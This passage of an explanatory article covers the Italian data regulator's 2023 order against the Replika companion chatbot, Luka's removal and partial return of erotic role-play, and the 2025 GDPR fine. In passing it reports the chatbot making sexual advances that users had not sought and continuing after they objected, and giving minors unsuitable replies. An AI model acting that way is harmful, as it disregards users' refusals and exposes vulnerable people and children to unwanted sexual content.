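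It is fairer to accuse Luka of neglect than of harassment over advances that nobody at the company wrote. Users had complained for years, and the controls the company had given them often did not work.

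## The Italian order and the removal of erotic role-play

### The order of 2 February 2023

The complaints about sexual content became part of a legal case on 2 February 2023, three weeks after Vice's report, when the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed an order against Luka. The authority announced the order the next day. Stanzione could act without the rest of the board because the case was urgent, but the order would lapse unless the board ratified it within about a month.

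The Garante gave its reasons in *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023). It said that tests described in recent press reports had shown that Replika had no filter for children and gave them replies completely unsuitable for their age. The Garante had itself verified that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block people even when they stated that they were underage. It also noted that several reviews in the two main app stores complained of sexually inappropriate content.

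Both app stores rated Replika for people over 17, but Luka's terms of service banned only children under 13 and allowed older teenagers to join with a parent's permission. The sign-up process enforced neither limit.

The GDPR regulates personal data rather than sexual content, so the Garante had to frame its concerns as misuse of data. It argued, for example, that Luka could not use a contract with children to justify using their data, because Italian law does not let minors enter into such contracts. The table lists the GDPR articles the Garante cited in 2023 and its conclusions on them in its final decision in 2025.

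| GDPR article | What it requires | Conclusion in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Lawful, fair and open use of data, and no more data than necessary | Violated |
| 6 | A legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for each use of data | Violated |
| 8 | Valid consent when an online service relies on a child's agreement | Charge dropped |
| 9 | Extra protection for sensitive data, such as data on health or sex life | Not among the final charges |
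| 13 | Clear information about how and why a company uses people's data | Violated |
| 25 | Data protection built into a service's design | Violated |

The temporary limitation barred Luka from processing the personal data of users in Italy as soon as it received the order. The limitation covered adults as well as children, partly because Luka had no means of telling them apart. A chatbot has to process a message to answer it, so in practice Luka could comply only by closing the service in Italy, and it blocked both the app and the website there. Luka also had 20 days to report what it had done and respond to the alleged violations. Pollina and Coulter (2023), in *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*, reported that the company risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

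### How far the order rested on users' complaints

The app-store reviews are the only documented link between users' complaints and the order. The Garante quoted none of them, but they probably included some of the one-star reviews that Cole had described in January.

The press tests are harder to trace, because the Garante named no outlet in 2023 or in its later decision. It was probably relying, at least in part, on reporting other than Vice's, since it described tests of how the bot treated children and Cole had tested how it treated an adult.

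Some press coverage made the connection look closer than it was. Tong wrote that the Garante had cited media reports of "sexually inappropriate content", but the Garante took that point from the reviews. Inquirer Technology headlined its 2023 article *Sexting chatbot ban points to looming battle over AI rules*. The Garante would have objected to the missing age check even without the sexual content, although that content made the risk to children much more serious.

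The Garante objected to Luka's mental wellness marketing because it thought an app meant to affect users' moods could increase the risks to vulnerable people. Jen Persson, director of the children's privacy group Defend Digital Me, went further and told Pollina and Coulter that tools designed to influence a child's mood should have to meet the safety standards for health products. The Garante did not mention harassment, the "NSFW" ads or the spicy selfies.

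The case therefore only marginally concerned adults who had received unwanted advances. The Garante said that the bot's replies conflicted with the protection owed to vulnerable people of any age, which could include someone like S, the rape survivor Vice interviewed. But it did not consider whether users had agreed to sexual messages, the main issue in the harassment complaints.

### How erotic role-play disappeared and returned

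Luka did not announce the removal in advance, so the start date is uncertain. A critical blogger, giovanh, wrote that Replika had begun filtering conversations as early as January and that features were quietly breaking. Other accounts place the start in February. Giovanh also wrote that by late January worried users were asking whether Luka would restrict romance, and that Kuyda assured them "we're not taking anything away".

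Shortly after the Garante's announcement on 3 February, users began reporting that their Replikas refused erotic role-play or changed the subject. The change was uneven at first. Vice found that its Replika mostly deflected requests for sex one day and suggested a make-out session the next. The spicy selfies had stopped altogether. Kuyda wrote on Reddit that Luka had added "additional safety measures and filters", but did not explain what they did. Many users heard from the administrator of a Facebook group, who said the news came from Luka, that erotic role-play was "dead". On 12 February, Kuyda confirmed that the filters were "here to stay", as quoted by giovanh.

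The restrictions stayed fully in place for less than six weeks. On 24 March, Kuyda announced that anyone who had joined before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version, according to Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023). She wrote that the only way to make up for users' loss was to return their partners "exactly the way they were". Newer users would not get erotic role-play, but Luka planned to work with psychologists and relationship experts on a separate app for romantic relationships.

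Kuyda said the next day that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back. This is weak evidence that few people cared about the feature, because users had about a day to learn of the announcement and find the setting. Butterworth, the Denver leatherworker, switched at three in the morning and found Lily Rose "instantly sexual again".

### Users' reaction

For many users the removal felt like a bereavement. Butterworth had called Lily Rose "a shell of her former self", and another man told Tong that Luka had "basically lobotomized" his Replika. Moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide hotlines. The Decoder reported that the filters sometimes reacted to ordinary affection, so people who cared little about sex were affected too. One man who had used the app for more than three years had to check every comment to avoid setting off a scripted reply.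 Users were also angry about money. giovanh accused Luka of advertising erotic role-play, selling year-long subscriptions to it in January and withdrawing it in February without automatic refunds. Some subscribers did get refunds.

The charge that Luka sold erotic role-play and then withdrew it is well founded, given the ads and the contents of Replika Pro. The blogger's more serious accusation, that Kuyda had already decided to remove it when she reassured users in January, is unproven. Her assurances proved wrong within days, but she may have been talking about a planned upgrade to the language model, or may not yet have decided how strict the filters would be. The claim that Luka kept advertising the feature while removing it is also doubtful, because on 3 February an account that appeared to be Kuyda's told users that the ads had stopped and that "the test was unfortunate".

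### The dispute over the cause

Kuyda told Tong in March that the change had nothing to do with the Italian order or pressure from investors. She said she felt she needed to set safety and ethical standards proactively. In an interview with Motherboard, Vice's technology section, she added that Replikas themselves had been taking romantic exchanges further, which comes close to acknowledging the behavior users had complained about.

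Others suspected that the Italian order prompted the removal. The Conversation's *I tried the Replika AI companion* said the loss of erotic role-play was apparently linked to the order, because users in every country began reporting it within days. Al-Sibai, in *Users Furious as AI Girlfriend App Suddenly Shuts Down Sexual Conversations*, noted that the change came "after lots of bad press".

The Garante had not ordered Luka to remove sexual content, though the timing suggests a connection. The Garante's authority did not extend to users in the United States, and once Luka had blocked Italy, filtering conversations elsewhere did nothing to comply with the order. Luka could still have wanted to avoid similar trouble in other countries. Robert Grosvenor, a consultant at Alvarez & Marsal, told Pollina and Coulter that the Garante was probably not the only European regulator considering action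 against companies like Replika.

The reported filtering in January supports Kuyda's account, since Luka could not have been responding to an order not yet issued. The report comes from a single blogger, but one who called Kuyda a liar and had no wish to help her. The blogger still thought pressure from regulators might have contributed to the final decision.

Luka's letters to the regulator, which the Garante summarized in its 2025 decision, suggest otherwise. On 31 March 2023, less than two weeks after Tong published Kuyda's denial, Luka asked the Garante to lift the order. The steps it listed with reference to the order included limiting sexual conversations to users who were active on 1 February. Luka clearly wanted the Garante to count this restriction in its favor.

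The letter does not prove that the order caused the original removal. It describes the partial ban Luka had adopted a week earlier, after giving the feature back to existing users. A company asking a regulator to lift a block is also likely to mention any change that might help, whatever the reason for it. In its first reply, on 3 March, Luka described plans to moderate inappropriate content, but the Garante's summary of that reply does not mention the removal of erotic role-play, which had happened about a month earlier. If Luka had removed the feature to satisfy the Garante, it would have had good reason to say so then.

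The cutoff date is weak evidence that the order led to the removal. It falls one day before the order, but Luka announced it in March and may have chosen it only because the filters were introduced in February. The cutoff was also a poor way to protect children. Luka had not checked the ages of people who joined before February, so a minor with an older account and a subscription could have qualified for the restored version.

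Investors may also have influenced the removal, though Kuyda denied it. Tong reported that many venture capital firms avoid businesses connected with pornography, and that Character.AI raised more than $200 million soon after removing pornographic content. Two members of Replika's board, both from investment firms, did not answer her questions. Luka had a financial reason to remove sexual content, but there is no direct evidence that investors asked it to.

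Luka most likely began restricting sexual content in January, after months of complaints and a damaging press report, and then moved faster or went further because of the Italian order. Kuyda may be right that the order was not the original reason, but her claim that it played no part is harder to believe.

### The conditions for reopening in Italy

The Garante heard Luka's case on 31 May 2023. Two weeks later, Luka promised to prevent sexual conversations in Italy once the service reopened. The company would offer a free version and a paid one that allowed romance but not sex, and paying by card would serve as an additional age check.

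On 22 June the Garante agreed to suspend the block if Luka met six conditions. By 28 July, Luka had to show users in Italy a revised privacy policy before they registered, put an age gate on every sign-up page, stop rejected minors from immediately trying another date of birth, and give people an easy way to see, correct or delete their data. Fifteen days before reopening, it also had to submit a plan for keeping out people under 18, possibly with software that looked for signs of a user's age in conversations, and a plan for letting users flag inappropriate messages so that the bot would not repeat them.

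None of these conditions banned sexual content; Luka had promised that restriction itself. The plan for flagging messages came closest to addressing the harassment complaints, because many users had said the bot kept making advances after they objected. Replika already had an "offensive" label for messages, so the Garante was asking for a control that worked rather than an entirely new one. In July, Luka reported that it had met all six conditions.

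### The fine and the court challenge

The Garante continued its investigation into how Replika had operated on 2 February 2023. It sent Luka formal charges in February 2024, and the company neither replied nor asked for a hearing. On 10 April 2025 the Garante ruled against it on three main grounds:

- Luka had not identified a legal basis for each way it used personal data, including the development of its language model.
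- Its privacy policy was available only in English, did not make clear that the service was for adults, and left out how long the company kept data.
- It had no working system for checking users' ages, either at registration or during conversations.

The fine was €5 million, according to the Garante's press release *AI* of 19 May 2025. That is a quarter of the €20 million maximum reported in 2023. Pollina and Coulter reported that year that Replika's revenue was $2 million a month, and at that rate the fine equals nearly three months of revenue.

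Luka had disputed parts of the case in 2023. It said its mobile app had an age gate before the order, but the Garante found that it had none. Luka also claimed to have an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have made the Dutch authority the lead authority in the case. The Garante rejected this claim because Luka neither named a Dutch company nor provided documents proving that one existed.

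The Garante dropped the charge about children's consent. It reasoned that Luka did not officially offer Replika to minors, and so did not need to establish a legal basis for serving them. It still held Luka responsible for failing to keep minors out, and cited sexually explicit messages as one of the risks this failure created for them. The Garante did not fine Luka for making sexual content available to adults, or for the chatbot's unwanted advances toward them.

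The new age checks had gaps. Someone who had lied about their age to register could later enter their real date of birth and keep the account. A minor whom the app had turned away could try again in a private browser window with a different email address, even an invented one. During a conversation, the app asked users to confirm their age only if they stated unambiguously that they were under 18. The Garante's technicians could flag a message as inappropriate, but could not tell whether flagging it had any effect. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to fix the age checks and the remaining faults in its privacy policy.

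At the same time, the Garante opened a separate inquiry into the data behind Replika's language model. It asked Luka what kinds of personal data it had used, how it had assessed the risks and whether it had anonymized the data. The inquiry therefore covers training the model on users' conversations and reactions, which the 2025 decision largely did not examine.

Luka challenged the decision in court. The Garante's website still described the appeal as pending in May 2026.
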